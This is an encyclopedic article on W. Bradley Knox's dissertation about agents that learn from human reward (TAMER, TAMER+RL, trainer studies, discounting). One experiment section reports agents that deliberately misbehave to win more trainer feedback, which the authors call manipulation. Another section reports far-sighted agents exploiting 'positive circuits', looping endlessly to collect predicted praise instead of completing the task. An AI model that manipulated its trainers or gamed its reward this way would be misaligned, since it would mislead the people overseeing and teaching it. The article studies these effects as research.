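# W. Bradley Knox's dissertation "Learning from Human-Generated Reward" (2012)

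## The problem of learning from human reward and the TAMER framework, 2008–2009

*Learning from Human-Generated Reward* (2012) is the doctoral dissertation of computer scientist W. Bradley Knox, written at the University of Texas at Austin with Peter Stone as his adviser. It studies how a person can teach a software agent or robot by watching it act and signalling approval or disapproval, for example by pressing a key. The agent receives each signal as a positive or negative number, called human reward. Knox calls this kind of teaching interactive shaping, after the animal trainer's practice of rewarding closer and closer approximations to the desired behaviour. He asks how, and to what extent, agents can use the information in human reward to learn tasks that require a series of decisions.

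Knox defended the dissertation on August 17, 2012, and it is dated September 2012. Chapter 2 defines the problem. Chapter 3 presents TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), the framework that Knox and Stone had introduced in 2008. Chapter 4 combines human reward with a programmed reward function, Chapter 5 covers the psychology of trainers, and Chapter 6 examines how far ahead an agent should look when its reward comes from a person. The dissertation won the department's prize for the best dissertation of the year, according to UT Austin's *Brad Knox* page. It was also one of two runners-up among eight nominees for an international award, which Winikoff (2013) announced in *IFAAMAS-12 Victor Lesser Distinguished Dissertation Award*. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places TAMER among the first work to resemble the modern method of that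 name, in which a model learns to predict people's judgments and its predictions are used to train an agent.

### Reinforcement learning in a corridor

Suppose a robot is in a corridor of three cells with a charging dock at the right-hand end. The task's states are the cells and the dock, and its actions are "left" and "right". A programmer gives the robot a reward of 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for every other move. The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function *R*, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution of starting states. Reward from a programmed function, like the 1 at the dock, is called coded reward.

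A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action in each state, for instance "always go right". Reinforcement learning algorithms search for a policy with a high return, meaning the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

From the leftmost cell, "always go right" earns 0, 0 and then 1, so its return is γ². That return is 0.81 at γ = 0.9 and 0 at γ = 0. With γ = 0, the robot has no reason to prefer right to left until it is next to the dock. An agent with a discount factor at or near 0 is myopic.

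The task is episodic if each run ends at the dock and someone carries the robot back to the start. Reward from the next run then does not count towards choices made in this one. In a continuing task, the robot leaves the dock and keeps going, and later reward can count towards everything it did before.

The hard part is credit assignment, which means determining which earlier moves deserve the single reward the robot gets at the end. This is easy in a corridor, but in checkers the coded reward may stay at 0 until the game is over, so an algorithm can need a very large number of games to learn. Knox and Stone wanted to reduce such trial and error because it is unacceptable outside simulation, where a car, for example, would have to hit road barriers to learn about them.

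### Cobot and the virtual kitchen

Other researchers had already let people give the reward. Cobot was a software character in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, and between May and October 2000 it took small social actions on its own initiative, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users or starting a word game. Users could reward or punish it with typed commands, and a hug counted as weaker praise. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues fed these signals into a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which credited each one to Cobot's latest action and, in part, to earlier ones. Over five months 254 users sent 3,171 rewards and punishments, but 218 of those users sent twenty or fewer each. Cobot did learn from the few who persisted. One devoted user liked "roll calls", a local word game, and Cobot learned to choose them for that user with probability 0.99.

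Cobot's average reward fell even as it learned what people wanted, because users' tastes changed over time and satisfied users stopped sending feedback. The field usually judged an agent by whether its average reward rose, and by that measure Cobot was failing.

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal then asked, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, whether human reward is the kind of signal these algorithms are designed to learn from. Eighteen participants taught Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen, to bake a cake, using the mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1. Sophie learned through Q-learning, a textbook algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state. All but one participant succeeded, but they used the reward channel in ways the algorithm could not interpret. Fifteen of the eighteen rewarded an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf, which makes sense only as a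 hint about what to pick up next. They also praised more than they punished, a habit that became central to Knox's later work.

Both agents tried to maximize a discounted sum of future human reward. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) was the first to point out that their discount factors were low. Cobot used 0.7 and the kitchen agent used 0.75, while agents with coded reward rarely use less than 0.9. TAMER effectively used a discount factor of 0.

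### The interactive shaping problem

Knox and Stone (2009) stated the problem formally in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. An agent receives a sequence of state descriptions s₁, s₂, … and chooses an action at each one. A trainer who understands a performance metric that the experimenter has fixed in advance watches the agent and occasionally sends a positive or negative number (h₁, h₂, …) that correlates with the trainer's assessment of the agent's recent state-action pairs. The problem is how the agent can use this information to learn the best possible policy π: *S* → *A*, as measured by the metric.

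The agent sees no coded reward. Knox and Stone write the setting as MDP\R, an MDP with its reward function removed, so that the trainer alone determines what counts as good behaviour. *The Interactive Shaping Problem*, which later restates the definition, limits it to tasks with a predefined metric because researchers could not otherwise compare shaping algorithms. In ordinary use, the trainer's own wishes would replace the metric.

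The abstract of *Learning from human-generated reward* describes a solution in broader terms, as a mapping from human reward to some objective such that an agent maximizing the objective generally does what the trainer wants. This separates the learning objective, which the algorithm maximizes, from the task objective, which the trainer has in mind. An agent can do very well on the learning objective while doing badly on the task objective.

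A trainer who gives reward only has to recognize good behaviour, whereas someone who demonstrates a task has to be able to do it. Most people could not demonstrate flying a helicopter, and almost no one could demonstrate controlling a robot with dozens of joints. Advice was another option, but with the language technology of 2009 it had to be given in a programming language or a narrow, hand-prepared subset of English. Knox and Stone also argued that giving reward takes less mental effort than demonstrating, but they did not measure this.

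### Two claims about trainers

TAMER rests on two claims about human trainers. The first, which Knox and Stone (2008) built into the original algorithm in *TAMER*, is that the trainer has already taken an action's long-term consequences into account. A person may punish a checkers move that loses no piece because she can see that it will lose the game. In the corridor, the coded reward gives no signal until the robot reaches the dock, but a trainer who knows where the dock is can press the approval key on the first step to the right.

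The other claim is that human reward lags behind behaviour only by the time a person needs to notice the behaviour, decide how to respond and press a button. This takes a fraction of a second or so, whereas coded reward can be delayed arbitrarily long.

If both hold, each signal is a label on something the agent has just done, and the problem changes its character. The agent no longer has to trace a reward back through its whole history. It has examples of the form "in state *s*, action *a* earned *h*", and it can fit a function to them by ordinary supervised learning. Knox and Stone suppose that the trainer has an internal function H(s, a), and the agent learns an approximation Ĥ(s, a), the human reward model. To act, it takes

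a = argmaxₐ Ĥ(s, a),

the action with the highest predicted human reward. In the terms of the corridor this is γ = 0: every term of the return after the first vanishes, and Ĥ serves as both the reward function and the estimate of each action's value. The model need not even get the numbers right. If Ĥ ranks the actions in each state as H does, the two produce the same policy.

In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) acknowledged that their claims were conjectures without experimental tests. Some of their practical experience was consistent with the claims. When they modelled human reward as a function of the state alone, the agent learned almost nothing, while a model of state and action together worked well, as expected if trainers are judging choices. The kitchen study counted against the claims, since rewards for an untouched bowl are not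 labels on recent behaviour. Knox and colleagues accepted this and gave their own example of a dog owner who shouts "No!" at a dog that is only looking at a cupcake. TAMER has no way to use such a signal and instead applies it to whatever the agent did last.

They also expected H to change during training. Someone teaching a dog to touch a mark on a wall first rewards the dog for approaching the wall, then only for touching the wall, then only for touching it higher up. In 2009, TAMER addressed this modestly, by using a learning method that updates with each new signal and gives recent ones more weight, so that Ĥ can follow the trainer's standards as they rise. Later critics based a larger objection on the fact that feedback depends on the agent's current behaviour.

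### The algorithm, step by step

The 2009 algorithm runs a short loop, once per time step:

1. The agent collects the human reward *h* that has arrived since the previous step.
2. If *h* is not zero, it subtracts what Ĥ predicted for its last action from *h* and adjusts the model to shrink that error.
3. It reads the new state.
4. It computes Ĥ's prediction for every available action and takes the action with the highest.
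5. It stores the features of that state and action, and waits for the next step.

In Knox and Stone's experiments, Ĥ was a linear model. Its prediction was w·f, the product of a vector of weights *w* and a vector of features *f* describing the state and action. The update is w ← w + α(h − w·f)f, where the step size α is a small constant. If the model predicts 0.2 and the trainer sends +1, the error is 0.8, and with α = 0.01 each weight moves by 0.008 times the value of its feature.

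The condition in step 2 matters because a zero is ambiguous. The trainer may have thought the action middling, but she may equally have been looking away, or have stopped giving reward because she was content, as Cobot's users had. An agent that treated silence as a label of 0 would slowly unlearn whatever had satisfied its trainer. The drawback of the condition is that a trainer cannot use silence to communicate with the agent.

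Step 4 contains no deliberate exploration, whereas reinforcement learning agents normally take some actions at random to find out whether an untried one is better. Knox and Stone found that always taking the top-ranked action was enough, because the trainer's feedback leads the agent to try other actions. If the corridor robot keeps going left, the trainer keeps punishing it until the prediction for "left" falls below the prediction for "right", and then it tries "right". This fails when the trainer does not know about a better action or cannot evaluate it. It also requires the trainer to punish behaviour that is merely adequate, since otherwise the agent will keep repeating it.

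An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm needs only a few changes to work as TAMER. The online supplement to *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* explains how to convert Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learns action values from coded reward. The programmer sets γ to 0, switches off random exploration and the mechanism that passes credit back to earlier actions, replaces the coded reward with the human reward *h*, skips the update when *h* is 0, and perhaps lowers the step size.

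### Which action did the trainer mean?

This loop suits slow tasks, where the trainer has a second or more to judge each action before the next, but many tasks run faster. In Mountain Car, one of the two test tasks, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so it had already taken several more actions by the time the trainer pressed a key.

Knox and Stone handled the delay with probability. They assume that each signal targets a single time step, and they choose a density f(x) for the time x between an event and the trainer's response to it. The credit for a step is the probability that it was the target. If the step began tᵢ seconds before the signal and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, then

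cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ,

and the credits add up to 1. Histograms of human response times in visual search suggested a humped density with a long tail, and Knox and colleagues first proposed a gamma distribution. For Mountain Car the 2009 agents used something simpler, a uniform density between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, on the view that nobody responds in under 0.2.

If a signal arrives just as a 150-millisecond step ends, that step gets a credit of 0 because it is too recent for any response. The step before it, from 0.15 to 0.30 seconds before the signal, overlaps the 0.40-second window (0.20 to 0.60 seconds before the signal) by 0.10 seconds, so its credit is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. The next two steps back, from 0.30 to 0.45 and from 0.45 to 0.60 seconds, lie wholly inside the window and get 0.15/0.40 = 0.375 each. If the signal arrived halfway through a step, the credits for that step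 and the four before it would be, from latest to earliest: 0, 0.0625, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.1875.

The agent then multiplies each step's features by that step's credit, adds up the results, and performs a single update as if the trainer had judged that sum. The model therefore cannot learn from one signal which of three or four actions was the good one, but it can learn this from many signals, because the right action recurs in the sums that receive approval.

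### Tetris and Mountain Car

Knox and Stone tested TAMER with human trainers in 2008 and 2009. The trainers used one key to signal approval and another to signal disapproval. They were asked to maximize the task's coded reward, which the agents never received and which Knox and Stone then used to score the agents. The trainers knew nothing about the learning algorithm, and at least a quarter of them in each task could not program.

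In Tetris an action was the final placement of a falling piece, and the trainer judged each placement while the next piece fell. Nine people took part, five with a background in artificial intelligence and four with none in computer science. The agents described the board by 22 features, such as the heights of the columns and the number of covered holes, and learned from how each placement changed them. By the third game they cleared 65.89 lines on average. Knox and Stone set this beside results that other researchers had published:

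| Method | Lines at game 3 | Lines at peak | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning (RRL-KBR) | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method (CE+RL) | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The zeros in the second column somewhat overstate TAMER's advantage at game 3, because those three methods play a hundred games or more before they first change their policy. A fairer comparison is with algorithms that, like TAMER, update as they go. Knox and Stone's Sarsa(λ) agent reached about 30 lines after hundreds of games, and the relational learner reached about 50 after 120. An earlier version of the relational learner reached 42 lines by its third game, but it lost this gain by the fifth and its designers rejected it. TAMER learned faster and performed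 better than all of these algorithms.

Knox and Stone tested TAMER's credit assignment on Mountain Car, in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth between two slopes to gather speed. It loses a point for every time step until it reaches the top. Nineteen people each trained three agents for twenty episodes, with the first agent counted as practice. Knox and Stone also tuned two Sarsa(λ) agents, one for the highest total reward after 3 episodes and one for the highest after 20. The average TAMER agent beat the agent tuned for 3 episodes throughout. It beat the one tuned for 20 episodes for the first five episodes, after which the two were about level, and its accumulated reward stayed ahead of both for the whole run. Agents with the five best trainers consistently outperformed both Sarsa agents, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the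 Sarsa agent tuned for 20 episodes. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen, though four people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The trainers had help from written instructions, which are reproduced in the supplement. For Tetris, these included advice to punish anything related to a bad habit and to reward heavily when the desired move finally appeared. The computer scientists who trained Mountain Car agents first drove the car themselves until they knew what a near-optimal run looked like, which weakens the case that a trainer need not be able to do the task. They were also warned not to reward an action they expected but had not yet seen. The kitchen study had found this habit in untrained people, and it is hard to know how much of TAMER's success depended on suppressing it.

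The two studies support the claim that TAMER agents learn quickly at first. In Tetris, however, the best search methods eventually cleared thousands of times as many lines as TAMER. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent, so more time alone would probably not have closed the gap. Knox and Stone suspected that performance was limited by the learning method, which made small updates of constant size, and perhaps also by the features, which might be enough to describe an excellent policy but not to model a person's reward. TAMER showed no such limit within the twenty episodes of Mountain Car. Still, they concluded that well-tuned autonomous agents eventually perform better, given many more trials, and they proposed using both kinds of reward, relying on the trainer's early in learning and on the coded reward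 for fine-tuning.

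## Combining human and programmed reward, and experiments on trainers, 2010–2012

Knox and Stone's proposal to use both kinds of reward became TAMER+RL, the subject of the dissertation's fourth chapter. In TAMER+RL, the coded reward alone defines success, and the agent uses the human reward model Ĥ only to learn faster. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, argued that human reward provides information that coded reward often lacks, while coded reward, which is correct by definition, makes up for the flaws in human reward. Those flaws arise because trainers make mistakes, get bored and settle for low standards.

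### Four ways to use Ĥ

The first experiments used the simplest arrangement, in which a person trains a TAMER agent and leaves, and a Sarsa(λ) agent then learns from coded reward with the finished Ĥ to guide it. On Mountain Car, four of the eight ways tried of using Ĥ worked well. The failures included giving the agent Ĥ's prediction as an extra feature, which did consistently worse than Sarsa(λ) alone.

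In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) named the four successful techniques and tested them again, adding a second task, Cart Pole. In this task, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. In the formulas below, Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the return from an action, β is the weight on Ĥ, and a prime marks a function that replaces the original.

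- Reward shaping: R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a).
- Q augmentation: Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), both when the agent chooses an action and when it updates Q.
- Action biasing: the same sum, but only when the agent chooses an action.
- Control sharing: with probability min(β, 1) the agent takes the action that Ĥ ranks highest, and otherwise Sarsa(λ) chooses as usual.

In all of these methods except Q augmentation, β shrinks after every episode. In 2010 it was multiplied by 0.98 each time, which leaves Ĥ with 13% of its initial weight after 100 episodes.

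The baselines were Sarsa(λ) alone and a TAMER agent that followed Ĥ alone. Action biasing and control sharing beat both baselines in both tasks, in total reward and in reward at the end of the run. They were also less sensitive to the choice of β. Q augmentation beat both baselines only in Cart Pole, and by a smaller margin. Reward shaping improved on Sarsa(λ) in Mountain Car but made no significant difference in Cart Pole, even at the best β that Knox and Stone tried. The Cart Pole results used a single Ĥ, which either Knox or Stone had trained.

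Other researchers had mostly suggested reward shaping, but it makes predicted praise part of the values the robot learns. In the corridor from the previous section, always going right from the leftmost cell has a return of 0.81 at γ = 0.9. If Ĥ predicts 1 for every step to the right and β is 1, reward shaping raises the return to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52, more than three-quarters of which is predicted praise. The robot has to unlearn that part as β fades. Under action biasing, the predicted praise makes the robot go right on its first run, but the robot learns its values only from the reward at the dock. Knox and Stone concluded more generally that Ĥ should influence which actions the agent tries but not the learning update.

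Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, had already found that reward shaping could fail in agents that learned from both signals at once. The agents improved while a person was training them, but their performance collapsed within 50 episodes after the training ended and took about 100 more to recover. By then Sarsa(λ) had spread Ĥ's predictions through its estimates of long-run return. Agents that used action biasing, which in effect applies a discount factor of 0 to human reward and the usual one to coded reward, did not collapse. Some of the Ĥ models would, if followed alone, have kept the car looping forever from certain starting points, but action-biasing agents with these models still averaged between −99 and −103 per episode, compared with −98 to −104 with sound ones.

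### Letting the trainer step in at any time

A fixed schedule for β does not suit a trainer who may step in halfway through learning. For this case Knox and Stone gave the agent a record of where training had recently happened. It keeps a number between 0 and 1, a trace, for each feature of the state and action. During training, the traces of the active features rise towards 1. The rest of the time, every trace decays. The agent then computes

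β = c (e · f) / ‖f‖₁,

where *e* holds the traces, *f* holds the current features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, ‖f‖₁ is the sum of those features, and *c* is the largest weight that Ĥ can have. If two features are active at 0.8 and 0.2, and their traces are 1 and 0, then β is 0.8*c*. Ĥ thus has a strong influence in situations like those the trainer has just dealt with and little influence elsewhere, and this influence fades everywhere once she leaves.

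With this mechanism, action biasing and control sharing both earned more reward than Sarsa(λ) in the 2012 tests. However, one author did all the training, and each condition had three runs, too few for a significance test. Training from the first episode gave the most reward over a whole run. When training began later, agents that kept what they had already learned from coded reward did better than agents that started afresh in three of four comparisons, and about as well in the fourth.

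### Teaching or critiquing

*How humans teach agents* examined what would change the trainer's behaviour, which all the work described above took as given. Knox and Stone ran two experiments with the psychologists Brian Glass, Bradley Love and Todd Maddox, in which undergraduates at the University of Texas taught a TAMER agent to play Tetris. Pressing the approval or disapproval key repeatedly strengthened the signal, up to a limit of 4. The researchers measured how often people gave feedback and how well they taught. To measure how well people taught, the researchers froze a copy of Ĥ after every 80 placements and counted the lines it cleared over 20 games.

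The first experiment varied what people believed they were doing. One group of 27 knew that the agent was learning from their feedback. The other group of 30 thought they were critiquing a recording of an agent that had learned earlier, although their feedback also trained an agent. Most of the researchers expected that people who knew they were teaching would give less feedback once the agent looked competent, as Cobot's satisfied users had done, and that the agent would perform worse as a result. If so, deceiving trainers might be the best way to get good training. The opposing prediction was that people who knew they were teaching would pay closer attention and train the agent better.

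The groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how well their agents played. A result like this can mean that a study was too small to detect a difference, so Knox and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how many times as probable the data are under one hypothesis as under another. The factors favored the hypothesis that the trainer's role made no difference, by 4.67 for feedback frequency and 4.28 for performance at the end of training. Starting from even odds, the probability that the role had no effect is then about 82% for frequency and 81% for performance.

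By convention, a Bayes factor above 3 counts as substantial evidence, but its size depends on what "some difference" means. Knox and colleagues used a standard default that puts half its weight on effects larger than one standard deviation, so the result is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. The instructions may also have hidden a difference. They were to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move, and both groups did so very often, which left little room for the teachers to reduce their feedback. The researchers thought the instructions had kept feedback frequent. For the next experiment they asked people to reward or punish only when they felt it was necessary, and people gave feedback less often.

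### Misbehaviour and the trainer's attention

The second experiment tested whether an agent can get more feedback by playing badly whenever its trainer goes quiet. Knox and colleagues expected this "misbehaviour", as they called it, to lead to more feedback, and the extra feedback to produce better agents.

| Group | People | How the agent chose placements |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 19 | Always the placement with the highest predicted human reward |
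| Reactive | 30 | Worse placements when its own trainer's feedback dropped |
| Yoked | 30 | Worse placements when the feedback of a matched trainer in the reactive group dropped |

A reactive agent tracked how often its trainer had responded lately, with each placement counting five times as much as the one before it. If a trainer who had responded to everything skipped one placement, the measure fell from 1 to 0.2, and one response then raised it to 0.84. The agent ranked the possible placements by predicted human reward and chose one at random from five: the best, the second best, the ones a quarter and halfway down the ranking, and the worst. It was generally more likely to choose a bad placement when the measure was lower.

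The yoked group was necessary because trainers might respond to bad moves with feedback, whatever caused them. A yoked agent followed the feedback record of another agent's trainer. It misbehaved about as much as a reactive agent, but its own trainer could neither cause nor stop the misbehaviour. If reactive agents received more feedback than yoked ones, the cause would have to be the link between the trainer's silence and the bad moves.

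The results contradicted both predictions. The greedy agents learned significantly better than the reactive ones (p = 0.015) and the yoked ones (p = 0.024). Every agent played greedily in the tests, so the difference was not just due to the bad moves reducing the number of lines cleared. Feedback frequency did not differ significantly between the groups.

The claim that misbehaviour draws more feedback comes from a second analysis, restricted to trainers whose agents consistently cleared more than 10 lines per game. Knox and colleagues reasoned, sensibly, that if an agent has learned so little that its preferred placements are bad, choosing a less preferred one does not look like misbehaviour. The exact cut-off hardly mattered, since late in training most agents cleared either almost no lines or more than 100. After they also removed anyone whose matched partner had failed, 10 reactive, 16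 greedy and 10 yoked trainers remained. In this subset the reactive group gave feedback more often than the greedy group, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

That is weak support, and the selection makes it weaker. Random assignment had made the three groups comparable at the start, but the subset included only trainers who succeeded, and success was harder with an agent that kept playing badly. Perhaps only unusually attentive people could train a reactive agent, while less attentive people could train a greedy one. The successful reactive trainers would then give more feedback even if misbehaviour had no effect on anyone. The subset kept 16 of 19 greedy trainers but only 10 of 30 reactive ones, though the removal of partners accounts for part of the gap. Knox and colleagues accepted that the selection biased any comparison of performance, and they drew their conclusions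 about performance from the full sample. They considered the selection justified for comparing feedback frequency, but the same problem arises there.

They also expected that more subjects would quickly make the difference significant, but a larger sample could just as well have shrunk the difference. They reported that reactive trainers in the subset gave more feedback than yoked ones, the comparison the yoked group was included for, but they reported no significance test.

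Even so, they presented the experiment as the first to establish a causal link between misbehaviour and a teacher's attention. Earlier classroom studies had found that children who misbehave get more attention, but these were correlational, and nobody can randomly assign real children to misbehave. The method's advantage is that an agent can follow such an assignment exactly. However, the data show only that the causal link is plausible.

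Li, Whiteson and colleagues, including Knox, omitted this qualification in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (2015), where they summarized the experiment as showing that a misbehaving agent gets more feedback but performs worse. This summary combines the subset's marginal difference in feedback with the full sample's difference in performance, although feedback did not differ significantly in the full sample, nor performance in the subset.

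### Why more feedback did not help

One of the two explanations Knox and colleagues offered for why the extra feedback, if there was any, did not produce better agents is that it was about the wrong moves. An agent that plays greedily collects the judgments it needs to choose between its best few options, whereas an agent that plays badly on purpose learns to tell mediocre placements from terrible ones. Because Ĥ was a simple linear model, fitting it to bad placements may even have made it less accurate about good ones.

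The other explanation is that the feedback got worse, for instance because the agent's behaviour frustrated the trainers. To separate the two explanations, Knox and colleagues suggested keeping the placements that each agent had experienced, replacing the trainers' feedback with the output of one fixed function, and training the agents again. If the misbehaving agents still performed worse, the placements would explain the difference. They left this test for later work.

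The 2015 study gave better evidence that an agent can increase its trainer's feedback, and its agents did so without misbehaving. Li and colleagues had 51 people train Tetris agents over the internet for up to a week. Some saw a bar chart of the agent's uncertainty about its placements, some saw a chart of the lines it had cleared in each game, and a control group saw neither. People who saw the uncertainty chart gave 3.9 times as much feedback as the control group, and those who saw the chart of lines cleared gave 1.7 times as much. Both increases were significant.

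The group shown the uncertainty chart gave the most feedback but had the worst agents, which finished at 645 lines per game, compared with 927 in the control group and 1,242 in the group shown the performance chart. Li and colleagues suspected that people had tried to shrink the uncertainty bars instead of improving the agent's play. The differences in performance were not significant (p = 0.24 and 0.27), so the study does not establish that the uncertainty chart did harm. Still, the results make it hard to assume that an agent will learn better with more feedback.

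### Neither exploration nor exploitation

Reinforcement learning researchers usually sort actions into exploitation, which means taking the action currently rated highest, and exploration. Knox and colleagues argued that the reactive agents' bad moves, which were meant to change what the trainer did next, fit neither category. The moves were not exploitation because the agent rated other placements higher, and they were not exploration because any information they gave the agent about untried placements was incidental.

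The argument does not depend on the disputed result about feedback, since an action can have this purpose whether or not it succeeds, but it does depend on what the agent can represent. If the agent modeled the trainer's attention and counted the benefits of future feedback in its value estimates, a bad move that won her attention back could be the highest-rated action, and taking it would be ordinary exploitation. Knox and colleagues therefore limited their conclusion to agents, such as TAMER, that learn the values of actions in the task and cannot include the person in those values.

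They described the reactive agent's behaviour as manipulation and did not think an agent that can manipulate its trainer should always do so. Giving more feedback takes time and effort, so they suggested that an agent might ask its trainer for feedback only when it lacks confidence in its own decisions.

Knox and colleagues were firmer about deception. They considered it ethically questionable to mislead trainers to improve performance, and the first experiment gave them no reason to think it would work. People who knew they were teaching an agent trained it about as well as people who did not know. They concluded that telling trainers the truth serves both performance and respect for the people involved. One experiment on one game cannot show that honesty gives the best possible performance, but anyone who wanted to deceive trainers would first have to show that doing so improves performance.

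## How far ahead the agent should look, 2012–2015

TAMER uses a discount factor of 0 because Knox and Stone assumed that a trainer has already taken long-term consequences into account. In Chapter 6 of the dissertation, Knox tests that choice. He asks which learning objective an agent should maximize to also perform well on the task objective, which is what the trainer wants done. The agent's designer cannot adjust the reward, which comes from the trainer, but can set the discount factor and decide whether the agent treats the task as episodic or continuing.

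An agent that maximizes reward can easily fail at the task its trainer intends. Knox and Stone give the example of a trainer who teaches a robot to come to her by rewarding every step in the right direction and withholding reward otherwise. A robot that maximizes the sum of future reward could step towards her and back again without end, earning a reward on every second step but never reaching her.

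Chapter 6 of the dissertation reports tests on episodic tasks and the first success with a high discount factor, which came in a continuing task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) presented the episodic tests while the continuing one was still under way. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) presented the continuing test and added two studies, one of agents that mostly update nearby states and one of a task with a failure state. The 2015 journal article, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, combines all of these and adds a continuing version of Mountain Car.

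### Steep discounting before 2012

The low discount factors of Cobot and the kitchen agent were typical. Knox and Stone checked the six earlier projects they knew of besides TAMER, in some cases by emailing the researchers, and found unusually steep discounting in all six, a pattern nobody had yet justified. Even the prosthetic arm controller's discount factor of 0.99 was steep, because the controller acted every 5 milliseconds. A reward one second away was therefore 200 steps away and counted for only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, of its value.

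Myopia needed a justification because a myopic agent can learn from its trainer what to do in each state, but not what the goal is. The trainer therefore has to micromanage. With a discount factor near 1, a very simple reward can describe the goal, for example 0 for reaching it and −1 for every other step. The agent can then work out a route on its own, possibly a better one than the trainer knows, and can find another if something blocks the first.

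### Trainers lean positive

Knox and Stone begin their explanation with how much people praise. Thomaz and Breazeal had found that 16 of the 18 people who trained the kitchen agent gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of the session, when the agent was generally at its worst. Over all of training, 69.8% of the rewards were positive.

Knox and Stone then added up the reward from 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 19 in Mountain Car and 27 in the Tetris experiment on teaching and critiquing. Forty-five had given more positive than negative reward in total, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more positive than negative reward even though their agents could not clear ten lines a game.

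These 46 people were all training myopic agents. General praise does not harm such agents, because raising every prediction by the same amount leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. The figures therefore describe people whom nothing discouraged from praising, and people might behave differently if praise made the agent worse.

### Positive circuits

Praise can lead a far-sighted agent into a positive circuit, a loop of behaviour that the agent can repeat without end and that earns more positive than negative reward on each pass. Most tasks allow loops, such as walking in a circle, and if people mostly give positive reward, at least one loop is likely to be a positive circuit.

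In an episodic task, the agent stops receiving reward once it reaches the goal. If the rewards around some circuit add up to more than zero, then at γ = 1 repeating that circuit forever has an infinite return. Going to the goal has a finite return, however large the trainer's reward for arriving, so an agent that maximizes its return will never go there.

The problem does not need γ to be exactly 1. As an illustration with invented rewards, suppose that a loop earns 0.5 per step on average, like the robot that steps back and forth, and that a 19-step path to the goal earns 1 per step. Their returns are

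loop: 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5/(1 − γ)

path: 1 + γ + … + γ¹⁸ = (1 − γ¹⁹)/(1 − γ)

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 5 | 50 | infinite |
| Path, if the goal ends the episode | 8.6 | 17.4 | 19 |
| Path, if the goal leads back to the start | 10 | 100 | infinite |

The agent goes to the goal at γ = 0.9 but loops at γ = 0.99, even though the path to the goal earns twice as much per step as the loop. The switch happens at a γ of about 0.964, where γ¹⁹ = 0.5. For the agent to choose the path at γ = 0.99, the trainer would have to add about 39 to the reward for the final step, which is about 39 extra key presses if each is worth 1.

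One possible remedy, shown in the last row, is to return the agent to the start when it reaches the goal and let the rewards continue. The agent then loses no future reward by reaching the goal, and the path is worth more than the loop at discount factors of both 0.9 and 0.99.

Researchers who added hand-written bonuses to coded reward discussed such loops in the late 1990s. Knox and Stone knew of no one who had connected these loops with reward from people, or with the difference between episodic and continuing tasks.

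### Two tests on episodic tasks

For the first test, Knox and Stone reused the human reward models of the 19 people who had trained Mountain Car agents in 2009. They froze each model, gave its predictions as reward to a Sarsa(λ) agent, and let the agent learn for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 discount factors. They cut off every episode at 400 steps. At γ = 1, the car never reached the top of the hill in the last 500 episodes with any of the 19 models. At γ = 0.99, the same was true of 18 models.

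For every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so it was meeting its learning objective even though it failed at the task. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents at γ = 1, and each was moving in a loop. The agents had performed well for a while before their performance collapsed.

Since the reward models were fixed, the trainers could not have caused the difference in results between discount factors. But they had been teaching myopic agents, and they might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently. To find out, Knox and Stone needed an agent that could look ahead while a person was still teaching it.

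They built one by combining TAMER with value iteration, a textbook planning method, and called it VI-TAMER. TAMER learns the human reward model Ĥ as usual. Meanwhile the planner keeps an estimate V(s) of the return from each state and repeatedly applies the update

V(s) ← maxₐ [Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)],

where s′ is the state that action *a* leads to. The agent has to know in advance where each action leads, which is easy in a small grid. The planner swept through all the states about 40 times per step, so the agent stayed within a few steps of the best behaviour under the latest Ĥ. If it did badly, the fault lay in the learning objective and not in a failure to maximize it. At γ = 0, VI-TAMER is in effect TAMER, although in these experiments the reward model also learned from steps without feedback, which the 2009 algorithm had skipped.

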